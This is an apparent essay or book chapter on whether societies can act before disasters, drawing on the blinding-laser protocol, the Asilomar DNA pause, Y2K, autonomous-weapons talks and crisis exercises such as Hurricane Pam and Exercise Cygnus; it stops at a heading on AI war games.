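Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a strong enough beam burns the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Few governments were interested. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes a second attempt, by Sweden and Switzerland, at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

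The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, the experts discussed whether anyone was likely to make these weapons and whether they would blind people. At the second, specialists in lasers and the eye went through the technical details. Opponents of a ban had been arguing that it is better to be blinded than killed, so in November 1990 the ICRC brought in surgeons and psychiatrists to compare blindness with other war wounds. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries joined some of the scientists. They disagreed about whether existing law, which forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, already covered blinding. A US Army legal memorandum reproduced by the ICRC points out that this rule is awkward because the law lets a soldier kill an enemy but limits how the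 soldier may wound one. Despite their disagreement about existing law, the great majority at the meeting wanted a specific treaty rule.

The chance to negotiate a ban on blinding lasers came from concern about landmines, which were maiming civilians in many former war zones, rather than from the experts' findings. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on mines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for any other subject. In Kingdon's terms, the harm done by landmines opened a policy window, and Sweden and the ICRC had a proposal on laser weapons ready.

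By 1995 the lasers were close to going on sale. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited a "portable laser disturber" in the Philippines that spring, and its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on a rifle. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the Army planned to buy about 2,500 and that, by the Army's account, the weapon could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Officially it was for disabling enemy gunsights and sensors, but a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact, and the lenses concentrate the beam on the eye of whoever is looking through them.

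Doswald-Beck thinks these two products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer say that the weapons were far in the future. A sales leaflet gave campaigners some of the evidence that usually comes from casualties.

The United States was the only country to oppose any protocol at the preparatory talks in January 1995. Its delegate argued that the trouble a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. In May Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, and at the end of July 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry. Pentagon officials argued about the matter all summer. The Pentagon awarded the LCMS production contract on 31 August, and the next day Perry announced that the department would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support an international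 ban. In October it cancelled the LCMS. Jan Lodal, a senior official, told Arkin that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

### What the laser protocol allows

Delegates in Vienna adopted the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) on 13 October of that year. Article 1 forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Governments may not transfer such weapons to anyone. They must also take all feasible precautions, such as training their troops, against blinding people with other lasers.

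Governments may still make and keep blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would need inspections, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and it excuses blindness that is a side effect of a legitimate use, including use against optical equipment. Arkin took this last exemption to mean that only the naked eye was protected. Doswald-Beck disagreed, arguing that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate and so cannot be a side effect. The second reading is more natural, but it would be hard to convict a soldier who claimed to have been aiming at the binoculars.

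The definition of blindness also fits laser injuries poorly. It requires vision worse than 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale measures blur, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. The delegates kept the scale because it was the only one recognised internationally.

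The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998 and had 109 parties by July 2023, according to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) treats the ban as customary law, which applies even to states that never signed. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser soon after the conference. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written to promote a ban on autonomous weapons, says that nobody has produced blinding lasers or used them in war.

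This is probably too strong. In the early 1980s Britain fitted some warships with a "Laser Dazzle Sight", which Doswald-Beck counts as a blinding laser, though the navy later gave it up. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reports that China's official military newspaper described the country's own "blinding laser weapons" and their recent improvements. A State Department official thought they appeared to break the protocol. However, the Chinese description also mentions damaging night-vision equipment, so some of these lasers may be meant for sensors. Owning blinding lasers would not break the protocol in any case.

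Dazzlers have spread much more openly. Human Rights Watch warned in *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998) that the Pentagon seemed to be turning some of its old blinding weapons into dazzlers. The difference depends partly on distance, since a laser that dazzles a person far away will blind someone closer. American troops in Iraq were injured by their own lasers. Stars and Stripes' *Military sees rise in eye injuries from lasers* (2009) describes two soldiers with permanent eye injuries, one of whom had shone a laser through a bulletproof window that reflected the beam. SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook Laser Dazzling* records Chinese use of dazzlers against Philippine crews in 2023 and against American and Australian aircraft since 2018. In November 2025 the crew of the Russian ship Yantar pointed lasers at British pilots who were tracking it, according to the Royal Navy (2025).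 None of this clearly violates the protocol. The ban seems to have kept blinding lasers from becoming standard equipment but had little effect on dazzlers.

The danger was real in that the weapons worked and two countries were about to sell or field them. We can only guess how many people they would have blinded. The ICRC warned that such weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and spread everywhere, but the Army expected to pay $85,000 to $100,000 for each LCMS.

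Some harm had already occurred. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) gives the ICRC's account of an American soldier blinded in the 1991 Gulf War by a flash from an Iraqi bunker. American military intelligence also thought laser injuries highly probable in the war between Iran and Iraq. These cases were not widely known, and the ICRC relied more on the example of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, whom it showed on the cover of its campaign brochure.

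Countries gave up very little by renouncing blinding lasers. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the programmes and concluded that the weapons had little military use, because other smart weapons could do most of the same jobs. Experts at the 1991 meeting also expected rich countries to keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most, after which their own troops would be targets too. The Army did lose a system it wanted, the LCMS. One of its managers complained in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* that the system was never meant for use against people and that the stigma of laser weapons had killed it.

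### Biologists pause their own experiments

Engineers had already tested blinding lasers, but the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 did not know whether it posed any danger.

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, another virus researcher, telephoned to object that if the bacteria escaped and settled in people, they might spread cancer. Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly easy way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, and it became clear that many laboratories would soon be able to do the kind of experiment Berg had put off.

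In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, among them Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* called *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, especially those that cause tumours, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. They said they had few data and were acting on a judgement about possible risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause, although nobody could enforce it.

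About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the research should proceed. Watson had changed his mind and wanted to go back to work without special rules. Most of the others preferred to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, with ordinary care for the least risky and sealed laboratories for the riskiest. A few experiments would have to wait. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, also pressed for researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

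The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Some experiments also required a weakened strain, with no more than one cell in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their NIH funding, but companies without it were free to ignore them.

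NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s most experiments with the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* needed no special precautions. In 1982 the agency's advisory committee considered making the remaining rules voluntary but decided against it.

### Was the DNA scare a mistake?

Watson came to think so, and said so for the rest of his career. Much of the later evidence supports him. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain could not easily be turned into an epidemic germ, because it had lost most of the traits a bacterium needs to live in the gut. NIH scientists also put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into bacteria and gave these to mice. In most versions of the experiment the mice did not become infected, and in the others the DNA was far less infectious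 than the virus. Decades of recombinant DNA work have not caused a known epidemic.

But nobody had these results in 1974, and scientists ran some of the tests because the pause had raised the question. A precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary, like insurance on a house that never burns down. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who thought the guidelines too weak, argued in a 1976 letter to *Science* that people can stop splitting the atom but cannot recall a new form of life. He was describing an irreversible error, and perhaps an unrecoverable one. Excessive rules are much easier to correct, as NIH showed by repeatedly relaxing its own. That difference can justify erring towards caution even when the danger is fairly unlikely, provided the precautions are not too burdensome.

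Earlier accidents with viruses had made an accident with recombinant DNA easy to imagine. Researchers knew that SV40 had contaminated polio vaccines given to tens of millions of Americans between 1955 and 1963. No clear increase in cancer followed, but the episode showed how widely a laboratory's mistake could spread. In 1967 a previously unknown virus from imported monkeys had infected laboratory workers in Marburg and two other European cities and killed seven people.

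The full pause lasted only about seven months, but the guidelines disrupted research more. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy the results and start again. The next year a Harvard group took its work on human insulin to a military laboratory in England because it needed a P4 (maximum containment) facility, and returned with contaminated samples. Genentech, which built its insulin gene from chemicals and so faced lighter restrictions, was the first to produce human insulin in bacteria, by 1978. Patients could buy it from 1982, so the delay to medicine was probably short.

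Another objection is that scientists decided all this among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers had invited a few lawyers and a group of journalists, but they kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which were the subjects outsiders had most to say about. The people who would be exposed to an escaped germ had no vote. Researchers who regulate themselves can also forestall stricter regulation by others. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none.

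Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did get a say when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976. The city council halted the riskier work and asked a panel of local people to study it. After several months of hearings, the panel let the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. Its members were not biologists but reached roughly the same conclusion as the biologists, which suggests that a more open process at Asilomar would have been slower but not necessarily worse.

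### Two missing digits

The Y2K fault was much easier to understand. Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. In 1999 a pension program could work out the age of someone born in 1935 as 99 − 35 = 64. In 2000 the same calculation would give 00 − 35 = −35, and the program might reject the record, pay the wrong amount or stop. Programs that sorted records by date would put 2000 before 1999. Others would leave out 29 February 2000, because they applied the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years but missed the exception for years divisible by 400.

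The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper one, called windowing, made the program read 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. With that cutoff, the fault returns in 2030, which the program will read as 1930.

The programmer Bob Bemer warned about two-digit years in print in 1971, and few people did anything for about twenty years. The earliest failures were small, but they made the cause clear. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited a woman of 104 to join its kindergarten, because its computer recorded her birth year only as '88. A few years later a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed whenever a customer used a credit card that expired in 2000. Engineers could also simulate the crisis easily, by setting the clock forward on a test machine and watching it fail.

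Governments and companies then spent heavily on repairs. The US Department of Commerce estimated in November 1999 that the country would spend about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001, or roughly $365 per resident, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. The lowest worldwide estimates were about $300 billion. These totals are uncertain because many organisations replaced computers they would have replaced soon anyway and charged the cost to Y2K. Congress helped in 1998 by passing a law that protected companies from being sued over much of what they told each other about the fault.

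Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A faulty Y2K repair stopped an American system for processing spy satellite pictures for several hours and left it working poorly for days. Some monitoring equipment at Japanese nuclear plants stopped without endangering anyone. In the worst known case, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the error until May. Two women had abortions as a result, and four who had been told their risk was low gave birth to babies with the condition.

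### Italy, Russia and the unspent billions

Italy and Russia had prepared far less than the United States or Britain, yet they also had no serious trouble at New Year, which surprised the experts. The State Department had been worried enough to let embassy staff leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova beforehand. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most of the spending had been unnecessary. He pointed out that many small businesses and schools in rich countries had not prepared and had no serious trouble. He thought it would have been cheaper, for most systems, to wait and repair whatever broke.

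Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that had prepared less also tended to depend less on computers, and their staff could still do many jobs by hand. They add that late starters could use the tools and experience of those who had started earlier. Their main point is that much of the world ran the same software, so when a large American supplier repaired its operating system or banking package, customers in Milan and Moscow got the repair too.

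This last answer is a good one, but if Italy was safe because suppliers had already repaired the important software, much of what American and British organisations spent checking their own systems may have added little. Comparing countries shows what each country's extra spending achieved, but not what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything. The evidence for that comes from the programmers who found faults in banking, payroll and benefits systems by reading and testing the code. It leaves little doubt that many systems would have failed. It does not support the predictions of long blackouts and economic collapse, which depended on many failures happening together and on nobody being able to repair them quickly.

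### Why nobody thanks the people who prevent things

After the New Year, many people decided that Y2K had been a hoax because the night had been quiet. They were mistaken, because the quiet night was mostly evidence of how much danger remained after the repairs.

Suppose that before a deadline, a fault has an even chance of being serious. A serious fault causes a disaster nine times in ten if nobody repairs it, and one time in twenty if people do. A fault that is not serious never causes a disaster. The table shows the probability that the fault was serious, given that the deadline passed without a disaster.

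| What people did | Chance of a quiet outcome if the fault was serious | Chance it was serious, given a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 9% |
| Repaired it | 95% | 49% |

A quiet outcome is strong evidence of a false alarm if nobody acted, but it is almost no evidence if people did, and the better their repairs, the weaker it is. Successful prevention therefore looks just like a false alarm to anyone who sees only the result. Distinguishing them requires examining the mechanism, as the programmers did, or finding a similar place that took no precautions. That comparison was misleading for Y2K because the unprepared countries had received some of the protection anyway.

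In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county votes in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra found no such gain from spending on preparedness, even though they estimated that each dollar of it saved about $15 in later damage. A president who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to spend on relief after a disaster rather than on preparedness before it.

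Voters may not simply be short-sighted. Relief often reaches a household as a cheque, while preparedness may be a drainage project few people know about. The study cannot show how voters would respond if they knew more. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even sensible voters may withhold support for prevention, because they cannot tell a necessary precaution from a politician's gift to a favoured contractor. Either explanation leaves politicians with the same incentive to favour relief over preparedness.

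The three cases depended little on voters. Diplomats and officials negotiated the laser ban while public attention was on landmines. The biologists restricted their own research and had their colleagues' opinion to worry about. Managers who repaired their computers feared lawsuits and losing their own records, and they would have borne much of the damage themselves. Preemptive action may be easier when the people who have to act would themselves be harmed by inaction, or when they do not need public credit for acting.

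### Fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control, since 2013 under the convention that produced the laser ban, but they have failed to agree on binding rules. In 2015 Human Rights Watch held up the laser protocol as the model and hoped for a new treaty within a year or two of the 2016 review conference. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations to begin that year.

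The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement on autonomous weapons. This is only part of the explanation, since the laser protocol needed consensus too, and the one government that openly opposed it changed its mind. The greater difference is the weapons' military value. The Pentagon could find no military need for blinding people, whereas Russia and the United States both want to be free to develop autonomous weapons.

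| | Blinding lasers | Recombinant DNA | Y2K | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One type of weapon | A few kinds of experiment | Dates in software | A broad and disputed class of weapons |
| Knowledge of the danger | Tested prototypes | Informed guesses | Known fault and exact date | Prototypes and some reported use |
| Who had to act | A few armies and arms makers | Perhaps a few hundred laboratories | Almost every large organisation | All major military powers |
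| Cost of restraint | Very low | Low to moderate | Very high in money | High in military advantage |
| Outcome | Narrow ban | Pause, then rules later relaxed | Few serious failures | No binding rules |

All three successes had a narrow target, and in two of them a small number of people could settle the matter at little expense. Y2K involved millions of organisations and hundreds of billions of dollars, but the effort still worked, probably because the date could not move and each organisation was mainly protecting itself. So high costs do not always prevent early action. Restraint is much harder to accept when it gives an advantage to a rival who may not hold back, as in an arms race.

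These three successes cannot show how often foresight works. People remember them because they succeeded, and a fair count would also include the warnings that governments ignored and the negotiations that failed. The most complete successes may also go uncounted because they left nothing to report. Without a list of attempts drawn up before their results were known, nobody can say whether preemptive governance usually works or rarely does.

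These cases show that governments and professions can act before a disaster of the kind they are trying to prevent. People may still need some harm to point to. The ICRC had gas victims and landmines, the biologists had contaminated vaccines and Marburg, and the programmers had small, embarrassing failures. The cases are also weak evidence about how people respond to a danger that is broad, has no known date and is profitable to ignore. Laws passed before any AI disaster have to deal with a technology that fits that description much better than a laser on a rifle does.

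## Exercises, films and demonstrations as substitutes for real crises

A simulated crisis is an exercise, war game, film, scenario or staged demonstration that shows a disaster without causing it. The Y2K programmers did something similar when they set their test clocks forward. Advocates of simulated crises hope they can make people notice and understand a problem as well as a real disaster would. David Kirby, who studies scientists who advise film-makers, compares such films to the Ghost of Christmas Future because they show a frightening future that people can still prevent. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan*, Kirby says the advisers on two 1998 asteroid films wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously.

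Of the six steps of correction, a simulation can most plausibly supply attention and diagnosis. It rarely supplies the first signal, since somebody must already suspect the danger to write the script. It lets people rehearse carrying out a decision, but someone must still make the decision and fund it, and people can forget a simulation as easily as a real event. Simulations are therefore likely to change what people notice and know more than what governments do.

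### The Day After and its audience

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast The Day After, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million people watched it, more than half of the country's adults, according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, who wanted an end to the build-up of nuclear weapons, got hold of advance copies and organised viewing parties. Conservatives feared that the film would frighten the public into supporting disarmament.

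The hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls, and a George Washington University poll found the same support for the freeze movement after the broadcast as before. Another poll, reported in Time, found that after watching, more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies and fewer thought war was likely. However, support for a freeze was a poor test of the film's influence, because polls in 1982 had already put it as high as eight in ten, which left few people to convert.

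Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, did find changes when they asked about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were thinking about nuclear war more, and more of them, especially viewers, intended to do something to prevent it. They were also less hopeful of surviving a war and less keen to survive one. They felt less able to make a difference, so the film may have made action seem pointless even as it gave people a reason to act.

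Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around the film, which is plausible, but the news was also alarming. American missiles began arriving in West Germany that month, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks three days after the broadcast. Where viewers and non-viewers changed alike, the survey cannot separate the film's effect from that of the news. It also measured what people intended to do, which is often more than they do.

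The film did not say who or what was to blame for the war. Its makers wanted to appear apolitical, so they dropped a reference to the missiles in Europe and refused the Pentagon's help when it insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film did not address how to prevent a war. Because the film gave no explanation, both sides could supply their own, as they had after Three Mile Island. Overpeck describes two politically active families whom a news programme followed. The family that favoured nuclear deterrence saw the film as propaganda for disarmament, while the one that favoured a freeze saw it as a shock to the complacent. Neither could point to a specific part of the film that it agreed or disagreed with.

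### What Reagan wrote in his diary

Reagan watched a tape of The Day After at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast, and his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October records that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which he already believed. A popular story nevertheless holds that the film turned him towards arms control and so helped bring about the 1987 treaty that abolished medium-range nuclear missiles.

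Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before The Day After was broadcast, called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and recorded a plan to "take it over" as an argument for existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz made that argument on ABC straight after the film. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for the day of the broadcast mentions an Errol Flynn film but not The Day After.

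The entry for 18 November also contains the best evidence that his thinking was changing. He wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them, and that he and Shultz had discussed a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. But he did not connect this with the film. The same entry describes a "most sobering" briefing that day on the American plan for nuclear war. He had received his first full briefing on such plans in February 1982, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that he was also influenced by intelligence reports suggesting that the Soviets had been genuinely afraid of an American attack in 1983. He responded that he would like to meet them face to face and explore this.

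Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched films with the Reagans, denies that any of them changed the president's views on nuclear weapons. Weinberg is loyal to Reagan, but the policy record supports his account. Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe. In his memoirs he connected the film with a decision to speed up research on missile defence, which was not what the freeze campaigners wanted. His distress is well documented, but no document shows that it led him to arms control.

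### WarGames and the computer security directive

The evidence is better for *WarGames*, a thriller in which a teenager breaks into the computer of the North American air defence command, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it on 4 June 1983. Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* that four days later the president described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". Studies and working groups followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of computers and telecommunications.

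Part of this policy predated the film. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the published text of the directive, replaces an earlier directive called PD-24 and continues some of its programmes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, also had reasons for wanting a new directive. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" NSDD-145 to gain responsibility for the security of all the country's information systems. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer and took charge of the drafting, had once worked at the NSA. Much as Kingdon would predict, the film brought the president's attention to a problem for which an agency already had a solution that suited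 it.

The computer scientist Willis Ware had already warned in 1967 that anyone who got into one part of a shared network could roam through the rest. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's new network begged his superiors not to burden the project with a security requirement. Years later, the screenwriters of WarGames asked Ware whether someone could really reach a military computer by telephone. He told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware's technical paper had achieved little, but its warning reached the president through the film 16 years later.

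Real hackers were in the news at about the same time. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) credits press reports about the "414s", a group of young hackers, with drawing attention to weak systems, and one of the group testified at the committee's hearings. Congress passed its first law against hacking that year, after members watched clips from *WarGames* in committee. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the film and how much to the 414s.

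The film may also have directed attention to the wrong people, because a hacker makes a more striking culprit than an employee with a valid password. The same House report found that journalists concentrated on hackers, although the greatest threat came from staff authorised to use the computers.

Members of Congress objected that NSDD-145 gave the NSA, a military intelligence agency, authority over civilian computers, and in 1987 they passed a law that limited its role there to technical advice. Kaplan writes that computer security then vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years. When real intrusions revived the issue under President Clinton, senior officials had forgotten the directive or never heard of it, and were shocked at how vulnerable the country was.

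### Hurricane Pam

The audience for an exercise is the people who would have to respond to a real crisis. In July 2004 more than 300 federal, state and local officials spent eight days in Baton Rouge planning for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that floods New Orleans. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed more than 1,500 people along the Gulf Coast, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

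The committee's chapter on the exercise, *Hurricane Pam*, traces it to a near miss in September 1998, when Hurricane Georges veered away from New Orleans at the last moment. The next year, officials began to work out what would have happened if the storm had hit. Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000 and got no reply. The money came in 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September. Planners usually write a plan and then test it, but those working on Pam had only about six weeks, so they held the exercise first and used it to write the plan.

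In Senate testimony five months after the storm, Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran the exercise, compared its assumptions with what happened. The table gives some of the figures from that testimony, *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal 2006).

| | Hurricane Pam | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in places |
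| People in public shelters before landfall | Over 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People displaced | Over 1.1 million | 1 million |
| People who left before landfall | 36% | 80% to 90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | Over 60,000 | 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

Pam's forecast of physical damage was remarkably good, but its forecast of deaths was far too high, partly because many more people left than the exercise had assumed. Beriwal suggests that officials pressed harder for evacuation because they had seen Pam's death toll. That is possible, but Beriwal has an interest in saying so. Katrina also moved faster, so it had less time to build up a surge, and the weather forecasts were accurate. The organisers had left evacuation before landfall out of the exercise to save money, reasoning that other plans already covered it.

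Officials did use parts of the unfinished plan. Rescuers in boats and helicopters took people to the nearest high ground, from which others were supposed to move them to medical centres. Participants had worked out this arrangement during Pam. The committee considered it only half successful because many of those rescued waited a long time for transport.

Transport was the failure the exercise had most clearly predicted. At a follow-up session in late July 2005, participants calculated that they would need 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a storm arrived, and noted that transport planning was less than 10% complete. The city had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the rest, and FEMA received a hastily written transport plan on 27 August, two days before landfall. The following night, a manager at the federal response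 centre found that the Pam plan assigned federal agencies several tasks that nobody had started.

A near miss had started the exercise, but small funding shortfalls delayed it. FEMA postponed a session planned for September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, complained that the delays left no time to produce further planning documents before Katrina. One former FEMA official thought the turning point for the exercise came when the agency's director, Michael Brown, returned from Asia after the December 2004 tsunami and began to support planning for catastrophes.

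Brown told the Sun Journal (2005) that he was "almost sure" the Pam report never reached the White House. But a deputy national security adviser had received a detailed briefing in New Orleans in November 2003 on what such a hurricane would do, and had reported back. In *Hurricane Katrina*, the committee found that Pam and other exercises had warned officials at every level, and that Louisiana should have thought harder about filling the gaps in federal funding. Everyone who needed to know about the danger had been told, but nobody was responsible for finding the buses.

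### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Britain had much longer to act on an exercise before COVID-19. Over three days in October 2016, about 950 people from central government, the health service and local agencies took part in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that had infected up to half the population and could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The official report, finished in 2017 but not published until October 2020, concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. It listed 22 lessons. One concern was whether care homes and other social care could look after patients discharged to free hospital beds.

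Officials then drafted emergency legislation that became the basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But the public inquiry into COVID-19, chaired by Heather Hallett, reported in 2024 that work on most of the lessons was still unfinished when the virus arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes.

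The inquiry also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism. Influenza headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and plans built around it did not allow for people who spread the coronavirus without symptoms. The paper says this made the response ineffective, which is too strong, because the choice of scenario was only part of the problem. The warning about care homes applied to either disease. In February 2016 officials had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus, in a smaller exercise called Alice. Participants asked for work on quarantine and contact tracing.

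The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus from China to Chicago, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. The health department's draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, too little money, and too little domestic capacity to make masks and ventilators. All three became serious problems within six months.

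Crimson Contagion is a weaker test of exercises than Cygnus, because no government could have rebuilt its supply of masks between October and January. But the underlying problems were not new. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, added the health department's handling of emergencies to its list of high-risk activities. It said that for more than a decade it had been finding failings such as unclear responsibilities.

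### Research on whether exercises change decisions

Pam and Cygnus are famous because the preparations failed, so they cannot show how often exercises work. Systematic research has mostly measured how participants feel afterwards, which is easier to measure than their decisions. A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants generally felt more knowledgeable and confident, but few of the studies looked at how they performed in a real emergency. People who have rehearsed the wrong disaster may also feel prepared. Evidence about the effect on budgets consists largely of individual histories like Pam's. A proper test would assign exercises at random to similar agencies and compare their spending a few years later.

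Psychologists have tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a fictitious disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had not tried to imagine it. Those who read about vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. If this applies to policy, a scenario that officials struggle to picture could do harm, because they may take the difficulty as a sign that it won't happen.

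Vivid scenarios can also be too persuasive. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through several possible futures for Canada and Japan, they came to find so many plausible that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The closest evidence on spending comes from field experiments published in 2015 by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, who asked transport specialists to judge long-term investments. The specialists rated an investment higher after a scenario in which it proved useful and lower after one in which it did not. Scenarios can therefore change what experts recommend, so whoever chooses the scenario has a good deal of influence. Mengesha and colleagues give an example from American emergency planning, where 12 of 15 official scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed what agencies prepared to do.

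### War games and scenarios about AI

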